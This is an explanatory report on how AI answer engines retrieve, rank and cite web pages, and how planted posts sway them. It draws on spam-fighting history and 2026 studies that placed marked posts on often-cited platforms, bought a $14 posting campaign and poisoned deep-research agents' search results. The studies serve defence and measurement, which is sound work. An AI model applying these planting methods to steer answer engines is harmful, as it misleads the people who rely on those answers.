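# How answer engines should weigh conflicting and strategically planted web sources

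## What does an answer engine do with the pages it finds?

An answer engine searches the web and has a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text) write one answer from the pages it finds, usually with citations. ChatGPT with web search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity are the best-known examples. Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025) reports that AI Overviews alone has more than 1.5 billion users. A conventional search engine returns a ranked list of links and leaves the reading to the user. An answer engine reads the pages itself, so it, rather than the user, has to deal with the fact that web pages contradict one another, many are wrong, and some people now publish pages mainly to change what answer engines say.

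Engineers call the general design retrieval-augmented generation, because the system fetches documents and then generates text from them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides it into writing the search queries, retrieving passages, reranking them, assembling the text the model will read, generating the answer and showing the sources. The companies publish little about their own versions, so most of what outsiders know comes from researchers who recorded the engines' traffic or replayed questions through the programming interfaces (APIs) that the companies sell to developers.

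### One question, step by step

Suppose a parent asks whether melatonin, a hormone sold as a sleep aid, is safe for a six-year-old.

The system first decides whether to search. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) treats this as a choice the model makes for each request, but in practice the model nearly always searches when the search function is on. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, Zhang, He and Yao (2026) found that ChatGPT searched for 98.6% of their test questions.

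Next the model rewrites the question into search queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. The first query might be "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", and after looking at the results the system may send a narrower one, "CHS-114 conference 2025". For the parent, the queries might be "melatonin children safety" and "melatonin dose age 6". In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded this step on ChatGPT's own website between March and July 2026. The quick GPT-5.5 Instant setting sent an average of 1.45 queries per answer, none of them in the user's exact words. The slower GPT-5.4 Thinking setting sent about 12, over three rounds of searching.

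An answer engine can also rewrite the same question into quite different searches each time. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) replayed 651 questions about home internet service through the API of a small ChatGPT model. Two runs of the same question on the same day had only 2.7% of their queries in common. The model kept 43% of the words in a question and added a brand the user had not mentioned to 28% of its queries.

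The answer engine then retrieves candidate pages for those queries. In recordings by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 Instant gathered about 23 main candidates per answer. Across twenty runs of the same question, it gathered an average of 132 different pages, of which 44.5% appeared in only one run and 7.7% in at least fourteen. Chen and Koudas found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries, although about half came from websites that did appear there. A parent who checks the answer with a Google search may well read different pages from the ones the engine retrieved.

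In this small example, the search returns ten results: a national health agency, two children's hospitals, a review in a medical journal, a commercial health site, a newspaper article, two supplement shops, a parenting forum and a video.

Reranking orders the fetched pages and determines which ones the language model reads. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, describe a reranker that scores documents for relevance and credibility, but commercial engines keep their formulas secret. *Energy-Efficient On-Device RAG on a Mobile NPU* (2026) documents a small, open system that runs on the user's own device. It searches by keyword and by similarity of meaning in parallel, then merges the two lists with a rule called reciprocal rank fusion. In the rule's standard form, with the constant of 60 used here, a passage gets 1/(60 + rank) for each list it appears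 in, and the system adds the scores. A passage ranked fifth in both lists scores 2/65 (about 0.031), which beats the 1/61 (about 0.016) for a passage ranked first in one list and missing from the other. A second model then grades up to 30 merged passages for relevance, discards those below a threshold or after a sharp drop in score, and keeps at most seven.

The grade in this design measures relevance, so a shop's page headed "Is melatonin safe for six-year-olds?" can score very highly even if it is wrong. The model reads only seven of the thirty candidate passages, so four passages, a small minority of the candidates, can make up most of what it reads.

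The model then reads the remaining pages and writes an answer. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an experiment on how engines distribute citations, uses an instruction designed to resemble those of commercial products. It tells the model to answer only from the supplied pages and, if they are insufficient, to "say what is missing instead of guessing". The order of the pages can also change which ones the model cites. When Chen and Koudas rotated eight real sources through every position, ChatGPT's small model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such preference.

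The model also draws on what it learned in training, which the search results don't show. In the same study, when ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the user had not named, 46% of the time it cited no page that named the brand. Training affected the searches too. The model included a brand in its queries 67% of the time if it would have recommended that brand from memory, and 11% of the time otherwise. In a further test, the researchers attached different brand names to the same product description and told the model that the names were random. The product still reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. These were small models answering shopping questions, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models or to medicine. But training can influence an answer, and a sentence about melatonin looks the same whether it came from a hospital's page or from the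 model's memory.

### Retrieved, used, cited, listed

"The engine found my page" can mean several things. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a page can appear in an answer, all of which come after retrieval.

| Outcome | What happened | What the parent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | The search step fetched the page | Nothing, if it went no further |
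| Used | The answer contains the page's content but no link to it | A claim without a visible origin |
| Cited | The answer contains both the content and a link | A claim and its stated source |
| Listed | The answer shows a link but none of the content | A source that contributed nothing visible |

Answer engines don't cite most of the pages they retrieve. In the replay by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT's model consulted 26 pages per question and cited three. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) reports a similar gap for an older Perplexity model, which visited a median of ten relevant sites and left a median of five uncited.

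Answer engines also list links that the answer may not depend on. Google says its AI Mode looks for more supporting pages while it generates a response, so that it can display a wider set. OpenAI says the Sources panel in ChatGPT holds "cited sources and other relevant links". The list under an answer is therefore not a reliable record of what the model read. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) make this argument at length in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*. They run a company that sells such measurements, and their argument goes against common practice in their industry. They captured 180 answers from ChatGPT's consumer interface. The answers credited 604 pages, and only five of those were among the 1,481 search results that the interface exposed.

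That seems to conflict with Chen and Koudas's finding that all 22,315 pages cited by ChatGPT had first come up in its own searches. The most likely explanation is that the two teams looked at different records. The API returns the sources from all the searches, whereas the consumer interface probably shows the results of only one. So citation does seem to require retrieval, but an ordinary user can't confirm this for a given answer.

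A citation does not show how much the page contributed to the answer. Zhang and colleagues scored each cited page from 0 to 1 by how early and how often the answer referred to it and how much their wording overlapped. ChatGPT cited about seven pages per question with an average score of 0.27, and Perplexity cited about sixteen with an average of 0.06. Overlapping wording cannot prove that a page shaped the answer, but a long list of sources does not show that the answer relied heavily on each one. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) also points to growing evidence that citations in AI-generated text routinely fail to support the claims beside them.

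### What one answer hides

On a page of ten links, the parent could recognise a health agency near the top, two hospitals, a journal and some shops before opening any of them. *Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three free engines on mental health questions, describes the move to answer engines as transferring the work of evaluating sources from the user to the platform.

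The loss is greatest when the results are few or odd. Guerra and colleagues imagine a parent who asks whether a supplement called "Ulvexa" is safe for a child. The seller invented the name and wrote the few pages that mention it. On a conventional results page, the parent might see a couple of blogs, a fringe forum and no reputable source, and would notice that something was wrong. An answer engine can turn the same pages into a fluent paragraph with a handful of citations, which looks much like its paragraph on a well-known supplement such as melatonin. The number of citations is a poor warning sign. In the audit by Nguyen and colleagues, Perplexity gave an average of 9.7 citations per English-language answer, with very little variation, probably because it displays a fixed number of source cards. Answer engines also don't reliably give explicit warnings. When Guerra and colleagues planted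 content about harmless invented topics, the engines flagged only 26.8% of the planted content that they used or cited.

The companies know about this. Google limits AI Overviews on searches for which little good material exists (a "data void"), and AI Mode is meant to fall back on ordinary web results when confidence in an answer is low. In May 2026, Google also changed how links appear in its AI answers (Budaraju, 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*). PPC Land's *Google adds 5 outbound link features to AI Mode and AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the changes give users more context before they click. That restores some of what a results page offered. But context about a link only describes the page behind it, so the parent wouldn't learn from it that no hospital or health agency has written about Ulvexa, which is what they most need to know.

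### Disagreement, error, planting and injection

When pages conflict, or an answer goes wrong, there are at least four possible causes, and people often run them together.

Honest disagreement is the most common kind of conflict between sources. Two children's hospitals, both trying to inform parents, might give different advice on how long a child can take melatonin because there are few studies and their doctors weigh them differently.

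Some errors are simple mistakes, neither disputed nor planted. A page may misprint a dose or keep outdated advice. The engine can also make mistakes of its own. Nguyen and colleagues found an answer about anxiety medication that cited Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise alongside a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic. They also found one about diagnosing depression that brought in the fragrance company DSM-Firmenich, apparently because psychiatrists call their diagnostic manual the DSM.

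Planted content is text that someone publishes mainly to change an answer engine's output. Because the definition depends on purpose, planted content can be true. For example, a shop is planting content if it posts accurate facts about melatonin under several names so that its brand appears in the engine's answers. Liu and colleagues stress that this takes little access, since the publisher only has to register an ordinary account on a public site and write a post that reads as normal evidence.

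In prompt injection, a page contains instructions addressed to the model, often hidden from human readers, such as an order to ignore the other sources and recommend a product. The attack works because the model obeys text it should only read. This is a separate security problem with its own defences, and it is outside the scope of this report. A planted page contains no such instructions and works because the model treats the page's claims as evidence, as it should.

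The categories can overlap. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, an engine that confuses similar names gives people a reason to adopt a name close to a trusted one. Still, the remedy depends on the cause. An engine should report an honest disagreement between hospitals, but if it treats a seller's planted page the same way, it presents an advertisement as one side of a medical debate. Comparing pages helps expose mistakes by unconnected authors, because those mistakes tend to differ, but planted pages can all repeat the same claim.

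### Three decisions

After an answer engine finds pages, it has to decide how far to trust each source, how much weight to give agreement between sources, and how to express any remaining doubt. It makes these decisions even if nobody designed it to, because any paragraph it writes about melatonin, for example, will rely on some pages more than others and convey some level of certainty.

An answer engine can use a website's reputation as a shortcut for deciding whether to trust a page. This works tolerably for a health agency, which controls what appears under its name, but badly for sites where strangers can post, because a planted post benefits from a reputation that other people's contributions earned. Liu and colleagues tested 22 publishing platforms connected to sites that answer engines cite and found low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting on 15 of them.

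Agreement among pages is the natural second check, and Google says it built AI Overviews to show information backed up by top web results. Google concedes in the same document that when the vast majority of web content takes one view, AI Mode's responses may reflect that imbalance. Agreement is informative when the writers reached it independently, but someone planting content can fake it for very little money. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14, and the vendor published 13 posts on a single fabricated topic.

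The engine's remaining decision is how to word the answer. It can tell the parent that the supplement is safe, that it is probably safe for short periods, that doctors disagree, or that it found no reliable information. The usual reasons for caution are that the pages conflict or that there are hardly any. A planter can remove both reasons by publishing several pages that agree where there were none. An engine that based its confidence on the pages alone could express more confidence about Ulvexa, on which every page has the same author, than about melatonin, on which real hospitals hedge and disagree.

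## What did search engines learn from fighting spam?

Search engines have dealt with web spam, meaning pages written to influence a machine, since the 1990s, and its history is fairly repetitive. A search engine ranks pages by some measurable feature of good pages, such as links from other sites. Website owners then learn to produce the feature without producing a good page, and the engine has to discount it or look for another. iPullRank's *The Vicious Cycle of SEO* summarises a talk in which Lily Ray, a consultant in search engine optimization (SEO, the trade of getting pages to rank higher), describes this pattern over fifteen years in the industry. People discover a tactic and share it, others rush to use it, and Google soon changes its ranking to end the rush.

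### Keywords and links

Early search engines relied heavily on the words in a page. A page that mentioned cameras often was probably about cameras, until website owners began repeating words to rank higher, a practice called keyword stuffing. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes pornography sites that added thousands of unrelated keywords to their home pages in invisible text. Other spammers put keywords in web addresses, because engines gave words there extra weight. Google still forbids keyword stuffing and hidden text.

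Links looked harder to fake, because somebody else usually has to make them. PageRank, which Google's founders described in 1998, treats a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that have high scores themselves. Imagine a reader who mostly follows links at random but sometimes jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. A page's PageRank is the share of time this reader spends on it:

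r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

The sum covers every page q that links to page p. ω(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the number of pages on the web, and α, usually 0.85, is the probability that the reader follows a link instead of jumping.

The weakness is in the last term, which gives every page a score of (1 − α)/N even if nothing links to it. Anyone who can create many pages can therefore accumulate score and pass it to a page they want to promote. A group of pages built for this purpose is called a link farm. Gyöngyi and colleagues studied 31 million sites that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003. They sampled only 50 of the sites that PageRank placed near the top, at roughly 87th to 751st, but almost a fifth of those they could classify were spam.

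Google's best-known response to bought and farmed links was Penguin, a 2012 ranking update. Google now advises that once a link spam update removes the effect of spammy links, the site can't regain any benefit those links gave it. Cancelling the benefit is fairly safe when nobody knows who made the links, because a heavy penalty would let a company harm a competitor by buying spammy links to its site.

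### How TrustRank works

Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed a different response to link farms. They started from the observation that good pages seldom link to spam, although spam often links to good pages. A link from a good page is therefore evidence in a page's favour, and a link to one is not. If people check a small "seed set" of sites by hand, a program can follow the links outwards and estimate which other sites are probably good. The formula is

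t = αTt + (1 − α)d

- t is the list of trust scores, one for each page.
- T is a table of the links. Its entry for row p and column q is 1/ω(q) if page q links to page p, and 0 otherwise, so each page divides the trust it passes on equally among the pages it links to.
- d is the starting trust. The pages that passed the hand check share a total of 1 equally, and all other pages get 0.
- α is again 0.85. It sets how much of the trust comes through links, and the remaining 0.15 comes from d.

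Because t appears on both sides of the formula, the program begins with t = d and recalculates the scores until they settle. Gyöngyi and colleagues used twenty rounds. The formula differs from PageRank only in the starting scores, d. PageRank gives every page the same small score, whereas TrustRank gives one only to pages that a person has approved.

Suppose the web has five pages. A health agency links to a children's hospital and to a parenting forum, and both link back to the agency. The seller of Ulvexa, the invented supplement, has a shop page and a fake review blog, which link only to each other. A person checks the agency and approves it, so d is 1 for the agency and 0 for the other four.

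The hospital and the forum then each score 0.85 times half of the agency's score. The agency's score is 0.85 times the sum of those two scores, plus 0.15. Solving these equations gives 0.54 for the agency and 0.23 each for the hospital and the forum. The shop and the blog score zero because no chain of links leads from the agency to them.

| Page | PageRank | TrustRank | TrustRank after the forum links to the shop |
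|---|---|---|---|
| Health agency (hand-checked) | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Children's hospital | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Parenting forum | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Ulvexa shop | 0.20 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Fake review blog | 0.20 | 0 | 0.18 |

PageRank puts the shop above the hospital, and TrustRank corrects this. But suppose the seller then opens an account on the forum and posts a link to the shop. The forum now has two outgoing links instead of one, so half of the trust it passes on goes to the shop. The shop and the blog link only to each other, so the trust that reaches them keeps circulating, and the shop ends up above the hospital again. A web of five pages exaggerates the damage, but the seller needed only one post on a page that the agency trusted. This worked even though the person who checked the agency made no mistake and nobody tampered with the agency's page.

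Gyöngyi and colleagues knew about this problem. They mention unmoderated message boards and "honey pots", useful pages that spammers build to attract links and then use to pass score to their spam. In their example of seven web pages, a bad page with a link from a good one scored 0.13, ahead of a good page at 0.12, even though the expert had already examined and rejected the bad page. Rejection only denies a page starting trust, so the page can still gain trust through links.

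On the real web, the method worked well at the top of the ranking. The team examined 1,250 sites by hand and kept only 178 as seeds, because they also required that an identifiable organisation, such as a government body or university, control the site's contents. They then sorted sites into twenty groups by TrustRank score. The top five groups contained almost no spam. The method helped less across the top ten groups, where 86% of the classified sites were good, compared with 82% in the whole sample. One team member did all the classifying, which took weeks.

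In that evaluation, a site counted as "good" if it showed no intention to deceive search engines, so a site full of honest mistakes would have passed. The team also set aside 22 sites that hosted many people's personal pages, because they couldn't call such a site good or bad as a whole. Answer engines can't set aside sites like these so easily. Reddit and YouTube, which also host many people's content, are among the most cited sites in Google's AI Overviews for questions containing the word "best", according to Ray's *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*.

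### Cheap volume and borrowed reputation

By the late 2000s, people were mass-producing articles as well as links. Content farms paid writers small sums for huge numbers of articles on whatever people were searching for. Any one article might be harmless, but together they crowded out better pages. Google's 2011 Panda update lowered the ranking of sites with a lot of thin content.

Language models have since made it possible to mass-produce pages with almost no effort. Google's current rule against "scaled content abuse" covers large numbers of pages made mainly to manipulate rankings, however they are produced. Google released another spam update in August 2026, and Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, relays reports that it focused on mass-generated AI text.

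A spammer can also exploit the reputation of a site that other people built. Google generally assumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its site. This is sensible, since a search engine has little other information about a new page, but it gives spammers a reason to rent space on respected sites. Google's example is a medical site that hosts another company's advertising page about the "best casinos". Some spammers buy a respected site's address after its owner lets it lapse. One example in Google's policy is casino content on the former site of an elementary school.

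Google introduced a policy against "site reputation abuse" in March 2024 and widened it that November, according to The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*. It began issuing manual penalties in the United States in May 2024 and apparently in Europe in January 2025, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025) reports. To judge whether the host site really controls a page, Google's reviewers consider several factors, none of them decisive alone: whether the page's design and quality match the rest of the site, whether anyone takes responsibility for it, and whether near-identical text appears elsewhere.

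The European Commission objected that the policy demoted news publishers for carrying content from commercial partners, and opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced that from August 30 these penalties would no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area. In a news report carried by Euronext, a Commission spokesman welcomed the end of a policy that had "unfairly penalised publishers". The think tank ITIF instead presented the change as a cost of the European law in *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026).

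For searchers in Europe, Google may now separate the disputed section from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. This looks like the better model for an answer engine, which could stop a section from benefiting from its host site's reputation without having to prove that anyone cheated. However, the process is slow. The separation isn't automatic, and Google says the section doesn't immediately lose the main site's advantages.

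The site reputation policy also exempts forums and comment sections, because site owners designed them for users' posts. A separate rule covers spam that users post there, but a planted post that reads like an ordinary opinion is harder to recognise than a casino page on a medical site.

### Google's 2026 rule on AI answers

Google used to define spam as content designed to deceive users or manipulate its systems "in order to rank highly". Its spam policy now also covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google's *Latest documentation updates* dates the change to May 15, 2026 and calls it a clarification. Ticong's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* (2026) reports that a BBC investigation had found that misleading web pages could influence the answers of AI Overviews and other chatbots.

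The new wording covers accurate pages as well as false ones, as does the definition of planted content. It adds no separate list of forbidden ways to influence an AI answer, and the older prohibitions on hidden text, link spam, scaled content and so on still apply. A guide Google published the same day gives one specific case, in which a site violates the scaled content rule by creating separate pages for every variation of a question, including the extra queries that the AI generates for itself, primarily to manipulate rankings or AI responses.

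The guide is less strict about "inauthentic mentions", such as praise that a company arranges for itself on other people's blogs and forums. It says these aren't as helpful as they might seem, because the AI features depend on Google's ranking and spam systems. It doesn't explicitly forbid them, although the general definition of spam seems broad enough to cover them. The policy also applies only to Google Search, so it doesn't directly address content planted for ChatGPT or Perplexity.

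Google enforces its spam rules through automated systems and human review, and sites that break them may rank lower or disappear from the results. In April 2026 Google added that it may use spam reports from the public to take manual action. Its policy page and changelog don't list how many sites it has penalised for manipulating AI answers. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on why the rule is difficult to enforce at the source.

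The most detailed outside evidence comes from Ray, who studied "best of" lists in which a company ranks its own product first. Around January 20, 2026, dozens of sites that relied heavily on these lists began to lose search traffic. Ray analysed more than 40 of the sites, some of which had published hundreds or thousands of the lists. Many had also mass-produced AI text, so it isn't clear which practice Google was acting against.

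Ray then checked Google's AI Overviews for 100 questions about the best business software, on three dates between April and June 2026. Google showed an Overview for 80 of the questions. Those answers cited 323 self-promoting lists, but in 224 cases (69%) they did not recommend the company that wrote the list. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a later figure of 83% and notes that Ray has a commercial stake, since consultancies like Ray's sell help to sites that Google has penalised.

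Ray's conclusion that Google changed how it treats these lists may be right, but the numbers don't establish it. Most of the companies left out were small, and the ones Google recommended had far more links and mentions elsewhere. An engine with no rule against self-promotion might have left out the same small companies. Testing Ray's conclusion would require knowing how often Google recommended comparable companies that had published no list.

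The lists may still have influenced the answers even when they failed to get the companies that wrote them recommended. For "best survey software", Google cited two lists by the company Pollfish and did not recommend Pollfish, but it did recommend several competitors that the lists named. Google had apparently discounted Pollfish's praise of itself while still using its lists as sources.

### Which lessons apply to answer engines

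An engine should prefer signals that are hard to fake, and it should judge that difficulty by the easiest way to get the signal. A forum may take years to earn its reputation, but the posts that Liu and colleagues bought cost about a dollar each. This is one reason that Gyöngyi and colleagues' seed rule is still useful. An organisation that controls everything on its site can stop other people from publishing lies under its name.

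The engine's designers should also expect people to adapt. When Gyöngyi and colleagues looked for seed sites, they first ranked candidates by how much of the web a reader could reach from them. Many of the top-ranked sites were spam, because spammers had copied an entire public directory of the web, links included. The measure was therefore vulnerable before anyone had used it to assign trust, and the researchers discarded about 17,000 of the first 25,000 candidates because no major directory listed them.

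Mentions now partly replace links as a sign that a company is well regarded, and companies are manipulating them too. Search Engine Journal describes companies that praise one another in their "best of" lists, and compares this to the old practice of exchanging links. Because spam tactics change, a test that uses only last year's spam will make a defence look better than it is. Designers need to test the defence against people who know how it works and have a reason to beat it.

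Search engines also have to judge pages as groups, because each blog in a link farm can look ordinary. The fraud is visible only in the pattern, such as thousands of web addresses that all lead to one machine. Google's rules cover people who set up multiple sites to hide the scale of what they publish. But penalising networks can hurt honest sites, since sites that link to one another repeatedly may be real partners. Gyöngyi and colleagues concede that real partners and link farms are hard to tell apart. When an answer engine can't distinguish them, it can treat the group as a single source, which harms honest partners much less than removal would.

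Other parts of the experience transfer badly to answer engines. Search engines mostly had to decide which pages to rank highly, and rank mattered because people read so little of the list. *Topical TrustRank*, a 2006 refinement of TrustRank that accounts for subject matter, notes that for most queries searchers view only the first screen, typically ten results. A spam page in fortieth place did little harm, so a method could largely succeed by keeping spam out of the top results.

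A planted page can influence an answer engine from any position among the pages the model reads, because the model can take a sentence from the last of seven passages as easily as from the first. An engine that sends a dozen queries for one answer also gives the page a dozen chances to be included, one for each query.

Link-based trust is weakest on obscure subjects. In the AltaVista data, more than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, and TrustRank gave every unlinked site outside the seed set a score of zero, whether or not it was spam. Gyöngyi and colleagues considered this tolerable because such sites ranked low anyway. But unlinked pages may be the only ones about Ulvexa.

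Finally, traditional spam usually needed a person to click on it. The visitor then saw the page and could notice its odd web address, clumsy repetition or casino advertisements. Ray cites a 2025 Pew Research study in which users clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits. Most people who receive a planted claim from an answer engine will therefore never see the page it came from.

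## How is content planted for answer engines, and how often does it get through?

Most of the planted content that researchers have measured is ordinary-looking posts on public sites that answer engines already read. Planting these posts is a form of generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing or placing web content so that answer engines retrieve, cite or repeat it. GEO can be honest, as when a hospital rewrites its melatonin page to answer parents' questions more directly, or deceptive, as when a supplement seller posts fake reviews.

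Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues named the practice in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*, which they released in 2023 and presented at KDD, a data-mining conference, in 2024. They had a language model rewrite web pages, for example by adding statistics and citations, and measured how prominently the pages then appeared in generated answers. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, compare this research with what GEO companies do. They point out that Aggarwal's team and most of its successors assumed that the engine had already retrieved the page, which a company selling GEO can't assume.

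### What gets a page cited

Chen and Koudas counted how often three answer engines cited each page over 90 days. Across websites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions, a common piece of generative engine optimization (GEO) advice, had 18% more citations than pages without one. The advantage disappeared when they compared pages within the same website, because it came from popular sites using these blocks more often. The same was true of summary boxes, author details and special markup for machines.

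The only page features reliably associated with citations were those that measured how closely a page matched the questions people asked. Pages whose title or best-matching paragraph matched a question one standard deviation more closely had about 14% to 16% more citations.

Even so, all the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same site. The researchers also replayed the questions and recorded how often ChatGPT's own searches returned each page and how high they ranked it. This record explained 32% of the variation. Some of this gap is expected because ChatGPT only cites pages it has retrieved, and a page's wording affects whether it is retrieved. But experiments that give the model the page directly skip retrieval, the stage where most pages drop out.

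The model's existing knowledge also matters, especially for famous brands. Some 47% of ChatGPT's citations went to websites that its model would have named for that question without searching, compared with 25% when the researchers checked the citations against another question's list. Small software vendors, about which the model had little information, depended on third-party pages. When a cited third-party page named such a vendor, the odds that ChatGPT's answer named it were about 40 times higher, compared with about four times higher for large internet providers. Little-known sellers therefore have a strong reason to want praise on third-party websites.

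### Sites that engines cite and anyone can use

Sellers can post that praise themselves on many of the websites that engines cite. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Fudan University asked ten answer engines, six Chinese and four American, 120 questions and collected 17,211 citations. The twenty most cited sites received 20.5% of the citations from DeepSeek and 70.8% of those from Wenxin, the assistant of the Chinese search company Baidu. On average, ordinary users could publish on eight of each engine's ten most cited sites.

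The researchers call this a "citation–governance gap". An answer engine's operator chooses which sites the engine relies on, but usually doesn't control who may post there or what gets deleted. Of the 22 publishing platforms the team tested, 18 put new posts online within minutes or with no visible review. Reddit was stricter, because its communities may require an account to earn some standing before posting and often delete unwelcome posts.

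A site that anyone can post on also carries plenty of good material. YouTube hosts videos from hospitals as well as supplement sellers, and the team counted sites, not individual pages, so the figures don't show that eight in ten citations went to amateurs. A reader can infer very little about who wrote a particular page from how often its site is cited.

In some cases one company owns both the answer engine and some of the sites it cites. About 24% of the citations from Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, went to sites that Baidu owns, nearly 14 times the share those sites received from the other engines. Baidu could check new accounts on its own publishing platform before Wenxin relies on them, while an engine that cites Reddit has to depend on Reddit's volunteers.

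### Following marked posts into answers

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether a newcomer's posts on frequently cited sites would reach the engines' answers. They published 27 articles on nine platforms, covering three topics: an invented concept, an opinion about an existing subject and an invented product. Each article contained markers, which were distinctive phrases or numbers that had not appeared in the engines' answers or in ordinary search results. If a marker turned up in an answer, the team could be fairly sure it came from the posts. They asked the ten engines the same questions every day for a week after publishing.

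Eight of the ten engines cited the invented concept within seven days. Only three cited the opinion, and only three cited the product. DeepSeek cited none of the posts. Qwen, an assistant from the Chinese company Alibaba, cited the opinion and the product but not the concept.

Over the full week, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited one of the team's posts and 7.5% repeated a marker. The paper also reports a 62.9% citation rate for the invented concept, but that rate counts an engine's answers only from the day it first cited a post, and it excludes the two engines that never did. The 17.5% figure is therefore closer to the overall success rate of planting that week, while the 62.9% figure measures how persistently an engine cites a post once it has started.

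The team repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including products, places and foods, and published three posts on each. Nine of the topics got through to at least one engine, and the most successful reached eight. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a marker. With only ten topics tested, the true share of topics that get through could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. Because the topics were invented, the posts also had little or no competition, so these rates would probably be too high for a claim about a real product that many people have reviewed.

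The choice of site made a large difference. The researchers wrote five pairs of matching articles about little-known places and put one of each pair on a site that engines often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site always appeared first. On the other sites, it took at least twenty posts for anything to appear, and forty posts on a self-hosted WordPress blog produced no citation within a week. This helps explain why planters now use other people's platforms instead of building their own sites, as link farmers did in the 2000s.

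Publishing more posts increased citations, but less than proportionally. Twenty posts on one site drew 128 citations, while a single post drew 24. Each number of posts was tested with a different invented topic, so the topics may explain some of the difference.

Deleting the posts didn't fully undo the effect. The team removed all 27 articles after eleven days, but ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, was still citing the invented concept four days later. A platform that removes a planted post after a week may therefore keep people from seeing the post, while answer engines continue to repeat its claims.

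The team paid $14 for posts promoting an invented medical imaging method. The vendor finished posting within 28 minutes of payment, and an hour later Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its markers. One purchase can't establish a success rate, but it shows that a customer with no technical skill can buy the whole process.

### Why one comment can affect many questions

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that the difficulty of predicting search queries protects deep-research agents from planted content less than one might expect. A person planting content doesn't know how users will word their questions, and the engine rewrites those questions. Deep-research agents would seem especially hard to target because they run many searches for a single question and then write a long report.

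The researchers, at Cornell Tech, gave three openly available agents 176 questions in eleven groups, each made up of different wordings of one topic. User-generated content, meaning text that ordinary account holders can post, made up 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved. In at least ten of the eleven groups, each agent retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for eleven questions comparing products.

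The agents varied the wording of their searches but used the same search engine and searched about the same subject. For subjects such as cancelling a subscription or choosing a dating app, much of the useful material is in a few popular discussions, which are relevant to almost any wording. Questions about weight-loss supplements produced hardly any recurring user-generated pages, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominated the results.

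To test the danger without posting anything online, the team put a program between each agent and its search engine. When a search returned a chosen page, the program added about 13 words recommending an invented product or service to the short extract that the agent received. The invented name could therefore reach a report only if a search returned the page and the agent then included the name.

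| Agent | Runs in which a search returned the altered page | Reports naming the invented product, among those runs | Reports naming it, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two and gives a planter's chance of success for any question on the topic, which ranges from 22% to 37%. The paper's headline range of 38% to 51% comes from the middle column, so it applies only after a search has returned the altered extract. The detailed results show that this range is the share of reports that name the invented product, although the abstract describes it as the share that cite the added text.

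An extract was usually about 25 words long, so the added text made up a large part of what the agent read from that page. The team therefore also tested whole Reddit threads, adding about 130 words to the end of up to three of them. The added words were at most 4% of everything the agent retrieved, but 18% to 31% of all reports named the product.

How often agents repeated the claim depended on its subject. When they received the altered extract, agents named an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in no more than 30%. The researchers guess that the models were more sceptical of an unknown currency. In a separate test of 460 questions about supplements, most of which the US drug regulator hasn't approved, one agent named a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

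The simulation leaves out some obstacles that a real planter would face. Moderators might delete the comment, and the search engine might never index it or might choose other text for its extract. The agents also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and current models may be harder to persuade. But the researchers put the text at the end of each page, where an agent is least likely to read it, and a real planter could place it higher.

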